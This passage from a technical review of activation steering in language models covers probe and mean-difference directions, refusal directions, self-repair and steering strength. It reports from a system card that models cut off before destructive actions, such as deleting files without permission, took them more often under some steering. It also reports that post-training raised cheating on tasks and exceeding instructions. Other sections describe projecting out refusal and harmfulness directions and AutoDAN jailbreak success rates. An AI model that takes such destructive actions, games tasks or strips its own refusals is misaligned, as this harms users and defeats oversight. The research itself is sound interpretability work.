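They then estimated how many directions the output is sensitive to. For each activation, one can find perpendicular directions whose squared capacities $g_i$ account for the output's whole sensitivity. The effective number of influential directions is

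$$\frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

This measure would equal $k$ if $k$ directions were equally influential and the rest had no influence. The median was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, roughly 1% of each model's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones. The influential directions also vary with the context, so a fixed steering vector can overlap with them on one prompt and lie mostly outside them on another.

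At equal length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions, which had 38% more than random directions. The 26% gap is much smaller than the steering gap that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness in two models. The experiments used different models and concepts, but the comparison suggests that poor alignment weakens steering with probe directions more than low capacity does.

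### Why context limits what a push can do

A push makes some tokens more likely at the expense of others. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before the push. Random directions gave the same pattern, so this limit seems to come from the context rather than from the choice of direction. The limit is still loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

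They also calculated the direction with the highest alignment for each concept in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. Even in later layers, the cosines between them stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. These cosines may overstate the differences, because alignment doesn't measure how strongly the output reacts, so a direction with high alignment can contain large parts that hardly affect the output. But when the researchers used the best direction from one text in another, it kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

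One experiment tested how capacity, alignment and responsiveness combine. It used 16,000 web passages of 256 tokens and added each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens. Cases in the top quarter of a factor counted as high, and those in the bottom quarter as low. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the effect on the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own mean difference could make that concept less likely.

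The three-factor formula predicts the effect by multiplying the factors, so some pattern like this had to appear if the formula was accurate. The experiment also shows that the formula still works for the pushes tested, and that unfavourable conditions are common in ordinary text. Exactly one factor was low in 26–31% of the cases compared.

### Where in the prompt to push

The last token isn't always the best place to push, though researchers often fit probes there. Shafran and Geva gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed along the mean difference for green at each token in turn. They calculated how much each push would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. Responsiveness was the same for every push because the prompt and the predicted word didn't change.

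The output was most sensitive to a push at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green", seven tokens earlier. A push at "green" therefore had 3.2 times the effect of one at the last token. The alignments differ by a factor of 6.3, which implies that the last token had about twice the capacity.

The same calculation can be used to choose where to steer while a model is writing. At each step, the researchers computed the predicted effect of a push at every earlier token and steered only at the quarter of tokens where it was highest. Compared with steering at a random quarter, this improved a combined score for concept and fluency in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Steering where the predicted effect was lowest reduced the score by 15.5%.

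The calculation can also add up effects on several later words, but it holds the text between the push and those words fixed. In practice, a push can change what the model writes next, and that text can then change its behaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes an effect that probably works this way. The researchers cut coding transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and let an earlier version of the model continue. Steering this earlier version towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to deliberate first and more likely to take the destructive action. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects.

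### Probes restricted to influential directions

If probes put weight on directions that hardly affect the output, restricting them to influential directions should improve steering. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged the output's sensitivity to each direction over their training texts, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained a probe on only those. They then steered 50-token continuations of 16 neutral openings and had a Gemini model score them for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept.

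| Model | Median improvement in steering score over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The improvement came mostly from clearer expression of the concept rather than better fluency, and it was largest in early and middle layers.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows why this can work. If $x_2$, which the best probe used only to cancel noise, does not affect any output, a probe restricted to influential directions can use only $x_1$. This probe detects the concept slightly less well, but its direction is the mean difference. In the experiments, restricted probes often steered about as well as the mean difference. The advantage of a restricted probe is that the same vector can both detect a concept fairly accurately and steer it.

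The restriction removes only directions that have little effect on any output. If a confound strongly affects another aspect of the text, such as formatting, the probe can still use it, and steering will still change that aspect.

### What carries over to suppression

All these experiments used pushes intended to make a concept more likely, but for small pushes the formula also applies to subtraction. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses the sign of the effect but doesn't change its size. Subtraction therefore has little effect where capacity is low, and makes the behaviour more likely where alignment is negative.

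A push may fail to suppress a behaviour because the tokens that express it are too likely, whereas the usual difficulty in promoting a concept is that its tokens are too unlikely. Suppose a push lowers the logits of all the behaviour's tokens by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If those tokens had a total probability of 0.5, it falls to 0.27, but if they had 0.99, it falls only to 0.97. Getting from 0.99 to 0.5 would require lowering the logits by 4.6. A model that is almost certain to refuse can therefore keep refusing after a push in the right direction because the push is too small.

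The losses of 84% and 95% are not estimates for suppression, because they were measured on web text in which most of the concepts were probably unlikely. The evidence that the best direction varies with context also comes from neutral text. Shafran and Geva avoided text that already expressed the concept because even random directions align with the concept there. Suppression takes place in that kind of text, so comparing the steering vector with random vectors is especially important.

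Counting tokens can also miss the behaviour. A model can use "cannot" less often and still refuse in other words, and cheating on a coding test has no fixed vocabulary to count.

### One direction for format, several for invented entities

The JSON experiment by Galeone and colleagues succeeded under conditions that make good alignment likely. Each row of a model's output matrix gives the direction that raises one token's logit. The researchers computed the format direction by subtracting the row for the code-block marks from the row for an opening brace, and added it only in the last six layers. Few layers remained to alter the push, so it should favour the brace over the marks. An activation's component along the same direction also showed which format the model was about to use. The switch between formats was abrupt, and at strengths below 2.5 the model still wrote the marks every time.

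Even here, the directions for detecting and controlling the marks were not generally the same. The mean difference between activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the marks.

The researchers compared three directions on questions about invented entities. The first was the mean difference. They built the second, a detecting direction, by subtracting the output rows for confident openings such as "The" from the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". They built the third, a refusing direction, by subtracting the rows for words such as "Yes" from the rows for words such as "cannot".

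| Direction | AUROC for invented against real entities | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.00 | Fewer refusals and more fabrication |
| Detecting direction | about 1 | Fabrication fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusing direction | about 0.7 | Refusals rose from 60% to 80% on 20 easier questions |

*The last row uses the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to the detecting one.*

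The refusing direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the detecting direction and −0.06 with the mean difference, compared with about 0.02 in magnitude for unrelated directions. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They interpret this small, consistent overlap as a sign that detecting and acting are separate computations.

But much of the overlap could come from their word lists. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while one adds the row for "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Using the same lists in every model could therefore produce similar cosines. The cosine with the mean difference avoids this problem, because the mean difference doesn't depend on a word list.

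They argue that the control failed because copying the entity's name overwhelms the signal that the entity is unfamiliar. When they converted the layer-25 activation for a question about Norlandia directly into token probabilities, "Nor" received about 99%. Removing the activation's component along the detecting direction left that prediction essentially unchanged, so the component had little influence on it. The rest of the activation was about 12 times as large as this component, but that ratio explains little because it would typically be about 48 for a random direction.

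The researchers also report that the detecting component lowered the logits of words such as "fictional" and raised that of "The", which often begins a fabricated answer. This negative alignment with refusal would explain why adding the mean difference increased fabrication. But it is unclear which detecting direction they used for this measurement, and the one built from word lists should lower the logit of "The", not raise it. Copying was even more dominant for real entities, so it can't by itself explain why the model invents answers.

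### Rotating the detecting direction

Galeone and colleagues next rotated the detecting direction $d_{\text{det}}$ towards refusal:

$$d_\theta = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\perp}$$

Here $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{det}}$, scaled to length one. At 15 degrees, the result is $0.97\,d_{\text{det}} + 0.26\,d_{\perp}$. On new questions, adding this vector at strength 15 raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things.

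These results compare the rotated direction with no steering, so they don't show how much the rotation contributed. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced refusals 85% of the time and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

The researchers also concluded that the cosine between detecting and controlling directions doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they used a mean difference as the detecting direction, the cosine was close to chance both for format, which they could control fully, and for invented entities, which they could control only partly. The cosine didn't predict unsteered behaviour either. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2-2B-it both had low cosines, but Llama refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma fabricated most of its answers.

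One proposed check is whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detects its behaviour almost perfectly, but the refusing direction has an AUROC of only about 0.7. Because only two behaviours were compared, this is a suggestion rather than a tested predictor.

### Why a vector that works on average can reverse on some inputs

The average effect of a steering vector doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, and that their reliability depended mainly on the behaviour being steered. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the activations used to build the vectors to try to explain this unreliability.

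One study steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 with mean-difference vectors, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each of 500 test questions per set, it measured how much steering changed the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour, relative to the answer that didn't. The average effect across the sets was positive, but the effect was in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets.

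The derivation of the three factors suggests how this can happen. The Jacobian differs between questions, so the effect of a fixed vector varies around an average $m$ with some standard deviation $s$. If the effects are roughly Gaussian, the share with the wrong sign is $\Phi(-m/s)$. If a third of questions move the wrong way, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations, and if 3% do, it is 1.9. As long as the effects stay proportional to the push, increasing the steering strength multiplies $m$ and $s$ by the same factor, so the share of reversals stays the same and each reversal gets larger.

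Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict stronger and more reliable steering:

- **Agreement between examples.** For each training question, they computed the difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering worked better when these individual differences pointed in similar directions. When they are scattered, their average may describe few of the individual cases.
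- **Separation along the mean difference.** Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. The researchers divided the distance between the group averages by the typical spread within the groups.

The second predictor is compatible with the finding that good detection doesn't ensure good steering, because the two results come from different comparisons. Braun and colleagues compared mean differences for different behaviours, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same behaviour. A clean separation along the mean difference can therefore be a sign that steering will work, even though changing the direction to improve the separation makes steering worse. The separation must be measured relative to the spread, since the plain distance between the groups did not predict success in *What Can We Actually Steer?*.

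In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to a mismatch between a single straight direction and behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training examples could produce the same scattered differences. The predictors can't distinguish between these explanations, and the evidence comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions.

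Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or an answer, produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. No format was clearly better than the others, and with each one, between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way.

### How training changes a direction's effect

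Further training can change both where activations lie along a direction and how later layers respond to them. Galeone and colleagues found a change in where activations lie when they compared Gemma 2-2B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The cosine between their detecting and refusing directions hardly changed, from 0.1197 to 0.1200. But the average component along the detecting direction was 23.2 units higher for real entities before tuning, and 49.8 units higher for invented entities afterward. A probe that used this direction would therefore need the opposite sign in the tuned model.

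The Claude Mythos Preview system card reports that the causal effects of SAE features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic compared the model before and after post-training on transcripts cut just before a misaligned action. Post-training had made cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions more common, and deception and destructive actions modestly less common. The researchers tried to trace these changes to individual features, but because the features' effects had often changed, a feature could become more active without the behaviour it had previously promoted becoming more common. They also found no clear correlation between the effect of steering with a feature and the change in its activity. The system card gives no figures for how often the effects changed, and the finding concerns SAE features rather than probe directions.

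## How a behaviour survives removal: parallel directions and later compensation

Removing a direction can leave a behaviour unchanged even when the direction contributes to it. Other directions at the same layer may carry enough of the same information to produce the behaviour on their own, or later layers may compensate for what was removed. The behaviour continues in both cases, so its survival does not show that the direction played no part.

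### Counting directions by removing them one at a time

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues published a procedure for removing everything that linear probes can read about a property. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, projects its direction out of all the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than chance. (A probe's null space is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.) With the usual penalty on large weights, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so after $k$ rounds the activation is

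$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,(v_i \cdot h)$$

The number of rounds can be higher or lower than the number of directions the model uses for the property.

The number of directions removed is too high in the earlier two-coordinate example, where $x_1$ alone drives the behaviour and the best probe uses $x_2$ to cancel noise. After that probe is projected out, a second probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.90, so the procedure needs two rounds and removes both coordinates. Projecting out the mean difference would have reduced the AUROC to chance in one round.

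The opposite error can occur when a model shows a behaviour whenever either of two perpendicular features exceeds 0.5. In this example, half the positive examples have feature values of (2, 0), the other half have (0, 2), and the negative examples have (0, 0). The first probe weights both features equally and separates positive from negative examples perfectly. Projecting out its direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1). The positive and negative examples now both average zero, no linear probe can beat chance, and the procedure stops after one round. But every positive example still has one feature at 1, so the model still shows the behaviour.

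Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in their 2021 experiments, under the name amnesic probing, and found that models often predicted almost as well after losing a property that probes read easily. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, because removing many directions does some damage whatever they contain. The example with two features shows one reason to be cautious about a null result: the layers may still read the property in a way that linear probes cannot.

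### Fifty-five probes for harmful content

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams and data theft. Each probe used the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. The researchers then projected out each probe's direction once and trained a second set of probes, which were also highly accurate.

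They take this as a sign that each kind of harm is represented in a more complex way than by a single direction. But as in the two-coordinate example, a second probe can be accurate even when one direction would be enough.

The 55 directions were nearly the same. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This model may represent harmfulness mostly along one direction. However, the ordinary prompts all came from one dataset and the harmful ones from another, so the shared direction could partly distinguish the datasets. On harmful and safe prompts from other sources, the probes' average accuracy was only 65%.

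| Intervention | Safe responses to 100 harmful prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 55% |
| Project out all 55 directions | 91 | 51% |
| Project out the dominant direction | 91 | 60% |

The change from 89 to 91 is a difference of two prompts, which could easily be chance. Subtracting the dominant direction worked much better. At the best strength, all 100 responses were safe, and accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. On prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method for getting around safety training, subtraction cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, subtraction greatly reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them.

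The weak effect of removal does not show that harmfulness needs more than 55 directions. Shah and colleagues intervened on the attention outputs of only five layers, so other layers and the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) could still write the same information into the residual stream. They also describe removing the subspace by applying the formula for a single direction to each of the 55. If they removed the directions one after another, some of the subspace survived, because projecting out one direction can restore part of an overlapping direction that was already removed. Subtraction avoids these problems by pushing the activation far enough to outweigh whatever remains. However, the judge scored only harm, so it could have counted an incoherent response as safe.

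### How many directions refusal needs

A better way to count directions is by their effect on the behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as they add directions up to $t$ and hardly improves after that. This must hold both when they induce the behaviour by pushing activations along the directions and when they suppress it by projecting the directions out. They count incoherent responses as failures.

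In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one direction was enough for refusals that safety training triggers, though different statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well.

The researchers also studied refusal in general contexts, using directions that contrast refusals of harmless questions with helpful answers. Projecting out five of these directions still did little to suppress refusal in Llama, and it damaged the text in Qwen. The directions for safety refusals also had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse every request.

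Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry. However, they computed the safety directions from prompts, before the model had responded, and the general directions from the last token of completed responses. By then the model has already refused, so the general directions may represent a consequence of refusing, like the cheating direction in *Emotion steering moves cheat*. In Llama, the general directions failed even on the safety refusals that a single safety direction could control, which suggests a problem with the directions themselves as well as their number. An instruction to refuse also stays in the prompt, where later layers and tokens can attend to it again after an intervention.

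### Different vectors with the same effect

If several directions control refusal equally well, a successful steering vector need not be the variable that the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that steering vectors are not identifiable for a researcher who can read and change activations at one layer, as long as steering has a linear effect. Identifiable here means that no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength.

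The proof uses the Jacobian $J_h$, the table of how much each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose some vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J_h v_0 = 0$. Then for any number $\beta$,

$$J_h(v + \beta v_0) = J_h v$$

and there are infinitely many vectors with the same effect as $v$. The stated assumptions are mild:

- The layers are smooth enough to have a Jacobian almost everywhere.
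- The prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to give distinguishable activations.
- At least some pushes change the output.

The argument also requires a vector $v_0$ that has no effect, but none of these assumptions guarantees that one exists. Llama's Jacobian has far more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee one either. Equivalence on every prompt requires $v_0$ to have no effect on any prompt, but Shafran and Geva found that the influential directions change with the context. Most directions have little effect in any one context, but the argument requires $v_0$ to have none.

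Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are inert, and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on the Jacobian, and acknowledge they haven't verified that the two agree. The method would find many inert dimensions in any large model, because 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions.

Their behavioural experiments compared steering along a mean difference $v$ with steering along $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector. Classifiers scored the responses for five traits, including formality and sentiment. The two sets of scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which the researchers consider negligible. In a further test on three sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the set that resembled the prompts used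 to build the steering vector. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifiers, but noisier scores normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

The two interventions also produce substantially different logits. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ changed the logits by 85–105% as much as steering with $v$ had. In Llama, the figure was 54–84%. The researchers emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits 27–53% less than replacing $v$ with a random vector, but geometry alone predicts a gap. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding the second vector. If all directions affected the logits equally, the addition would therefore change them 29% less, which is close to the 27–33% measured in Qwen.

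Despite these objections, a weaker version of the theorem's practical warning holds. Quite different vectors can get similar classifier scores, so a good score does not establish which direction the model uses.

Two vectors can suppress a behaviour equally well when used for steering, yet one of them can fail to remove it when projected out. Let $u$ be the direction the model uses, let $n$ be a perpendicular direction with no effect on the output, and let $v = u + 2n$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the output as much as adding $\alpha u$. But if an activation has a component of 1 along $u$ and 0 along $n$, projecting out $u$ reduces the component along $u$ to 0, while projecting out $v$ reduces it only to 0.8.

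### The hydra effect

Even if an experimenter removes the right direction completely, later layers can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model from Google DeepMind. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. At the last token, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with their output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

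They distinguished two effects of this replacement. The direct effect is the change in the logit if the outputs of all other layers stay as they were. The total effect is the change when the later layers are free to respond:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{change in the later layers' contributions}$$

For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss. This is surprising because later layers may depend on the missing output, which could add to the loss. In one example, after the researchers replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an output that directly added 1 to the answer's logit lowered it by only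 about 0.3.

Researchers had already seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla showed the same effect even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward redundancy. The phenomenon became known as self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

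McGrath and colleagues removed the whole output of a layer's attention heads at one token. They leave open whether later layers also compensate when a single feature is missing, the case that matters for probe directions.

### Pushes that fade between layers

Layers also counteract one another without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, most layers in the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with cosines typically between −0.15 and −0.3. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

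Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by varying how much of the earlier layer's output reached it, from none to double the normal amount. The more output the later layer received, the more strongly it opposed that output, in almost direct proportion. When they removed the output entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, instead wrote in the same direction as the missing output. This resembles self-repair, although they caution that it could have a different mechanism from the ordinary corrections.

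The next layer does not treat every direction alike. Suppose it responds to a small push $\alpha v$ by adding $\lambda \alpha v$. The residual stream then contains

$$(1 + \lambda)\,\alpha v$$

Where one layer corrected another, the values of $\lambda$ for the main directions in the earlier layer's output clustered near −1 and near 0.5. At −1, a push along the direction disappears after one layer, and at 0.5 it grows by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large pushes to overcome these corrections, and that it might work better along directions the next layer doesn't correct. They did not test either idea by steering.

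A steering effect did fade in an experiment on stories. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories one sentence at a time and asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening each story was so far. Linear probes could predict its ratings from activations recorded while it read the story, before any question about emotion.

When the researchers steered along a probe's weights at a single layer, the ratings did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the emotion score moved at the steered layer but returned to normal within a few layers. When the researchers steered at seven or eight neighbouring layers, the change lasted to the output and the ratings moved. They conclude that steering at a single layer failed because later layers undid the change.

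The mean difference, however, worked at a single layer. If later layers repaired any change to the represented emotion, they should have repaired that one too. Later layers may correct some directions and leave others alone, as in the work by Patrawala and colleagues. Alternatively, they may hardly use the direction given by the probe's weights. The push could then have stayed in the residual stream without affecting anything, while the probes at later layers stopped registering it because their weights are different. Activations also tend to grow longer from layer to layer, which makes a push of fixed size relatively smaller.

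To separate these explanations, one could subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one at each later layer and measure how much of the difference lies along the original push. If that component shrinks towards zero, later layers are cancelling the push. If it stays the same, they are not responding to it. Success from pushing at many layers doesn't show which explanation is right, because several pushes add up to a larger one. Bigelow and colleagues tested this in only one model. Once the push covered several layers, the probe directions had a larger maximum effect than the mean difference, but they also had more effect on concepts other than the target.

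### Recovery in the text that follows

Later tokens can also compensate for the steering. The words a steered model generates become part of its input and can lead it back to the original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a model interrupts itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and starts again while the steering continues.

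Researchers gave five models 38 requests to explain something and steered each response along an SAE feature for an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

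Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first, which the researchers count as resistance. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Steering with vectors computed from Wikipedia text instead of SAE features gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on using an SAE.

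Further controls tested what causes the recovery:

- **Off-topic text without steering.** The researchers took the openings of steered responses and let an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue them. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its restarts improved the response, compared with about 50%. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model does not need to detect the steering itself.
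- **On-topic text with steering.** After a restart, relevant text might be enough to keep the response on topic. In 447 cases, steered text scored 8.7 with no such text before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matched length, and 54.5 in the model's own corrected response. Recent relevant text thus accounts for about half the gain.
- **Removing SAE features.** The team found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant responses. Holding them at zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random features with similar activity left it at 4.2%, within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut the rate by 30–45%.

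Recent text explains half of the gain. The other half could come from internal mechanisms, such as those 26 features, or from the wording of the correction. Instructing the model to return to the topic after any digression raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, so the prompt can make this kind of compensation much more common.

The 3.8% figure does not estimate how often suppression fails. McKenzie and colleagues steered towards topics unrelated to the request, which makes the resulting error easy to recognise in the text. They did not test probe directions or subtract a behaviour that the prompt invited. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the figure excludes responses that drifted back to the subject without comment. But when an experimenter suppresses a behaviour that the prompt calls for, the model can still attend to the prompt at every later token, which can trigger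 the behaviour again.

### Telling compensation from a direction that never mattered

When a behaviour survives removal, the later layers' outputs provide the evidence that the final text cannot. McGrath and colleagues use a small model to make the point. The output is the sum of what the removed part contributes and what the later layers add:

| Case | Before removal | After removal | After removal, with later layers held at their original outputs |
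|---|---|---|---|
| Never mattered | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Later layers always cancel it | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 |
| Later layers compensate | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

*The first number in each sum is the removed part's contribution, and the second is the later layers' contribution. The first row is added here for comparison.*

Removing the direction leaves the output unchanged in all three cases. Holding the later layers at their original outputs distinguishes the cases, because those layers can no longer respond to the removal. If the output then falls, the direction had a direct effect that the later layers' response was hiding. If those layers began to contribute only after the removal, they were compensating for it. If they had been subtracting the direction's contribution all along, the model was already cancelling it.

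Holding later layers fixed while steering stops them from compensating, but it also blocks the normal effect of a direction that works through them, so the test can miss such a direction. In the Chinchilla model, replacing the output of an early layer had almost no direct effect but a large total effect. To find which later layers restore the behaviour in such a case, the experimenter has to let some of them respond while holding others fixed.

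When two parallel directions at the same layer are each strong enough to produce the behaviour, removing one may not change later layers at all, so detecting this redundancy requires another comparison. Researchers can remove each direction alone and then both together. If the directions are redundant, the behaviour should persist after either single removal but stop when both are removed. This test still needs a control that removes random directions, because removing more of the activation also does more damage.

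To test for compensation through the text, the experimenter can keep the words of the model's original response fixed and measure their probability with the direction removed. If removal makes those words much less likely, but the model still shows the behaviour when it writes freely, then the direction did affect the next-token predictions and the model reached the same behaviour by another route.

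## How steering strength changes behaviour and text quality

When later layers or later words counteract steering, an experimenter can increase its strength. But the effect stays proportional to the strength only while the strength is low. Doubling a high strength may add little to the effect and make the text unreadable.

### Why a large push has diminishing returns

The attention heads and MLPs in a layer read a rescaled copy of the residual stream. As *Angular Steering* (2025) sets out, a layer works in two steps:

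$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}}))$$

"Norm" brings every activation to a standard length, so making an activation longer doesn't strengthen the signal to the next layer, which depends only on the activation's direction. "Norm" also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which the calculation below ignores.

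Suppose an activation has length $r$ and the unit steering vector $v$ is perpendicular to it. Adding $\alpha v$ gives an activation of length $\sqrt{r^2 + \alpha^2}$. After rescaling, the original content shrinks to $r/\sqrt{r^2 + \alpha^2}$ of its former size, and the component along $v$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{r^2 + \alpha^2}$ of the total length.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Original content that remains | Component along $v$ | Angle turned |
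|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1$r$ | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |
| $r$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3$r$ | 0.32 | 0.95 | 72° |
| 6$r$ | 0.16 | 0.99 | 81° |

Doubling the strength from 0.1$r$ to 0.2$r$ almost doubles the component along $v$, while doubling it from 3$r$ to 6$r$ raises the component only from 0.95 to 0.99. The second doubling also halves what remains of the original content, including information the model had computed about the prompt. Steering can change behaviour at strengths far too low to cause much of this loss. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, steering by a tenth of the activation's length was enough.

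If an activation already points partly along $v$, subtracting a small amount of $v$ does not shrink its other content after rescaling. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a component of 3 along $v$. Subtracting 3 shortens it to about 9.5, so rescaling slightly enlarges everything else. Subtracting 6 makes the component −3 and returns the length to 10. After rescaling, the other content is smaller than it was originally only if more than 6 is subtracted, although a component of −3 may already be unusual for the model.

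### Effects that grow steadily and damage that accelerates

For a small push, the change in a behaviour's probability is proportional to $\alpha$ under the three-factor formula, while the disturbance to the output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $\alpha^2$. The divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its slope is zero at $\alpha = 0$. The loss of original content also grows roughly quadratically, from 0.5% for a push of 0.1$r$ to 1.9% for one of 0.2$r$.

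As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the benefit of steering is $4\alpha$ and its cost is $0.5\alpha^2$:

$$\text{net benefit} = 4\alpha - 0.5\alpha^2$$

The net benefit peaks at $\alpha = 4$, where the benefit is 16 and the damage to the text is 8. At $\alpha = 8$ both are 32, so steering at twice the best strength is no better than not steering. The position of the peak depends on how much damage the experimenter will accept for a given reduction in the behaviour.

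In a long response, a gradual decline in text quality as steering strength increases can look like a sudden collapse. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the text permanently off course. This then happens in 18% of 200-token responses. If doubling the strength quadruples the chance per token, the first doubling raises the share to 55% and the second raises it to 96%.

### A theory of steering strength

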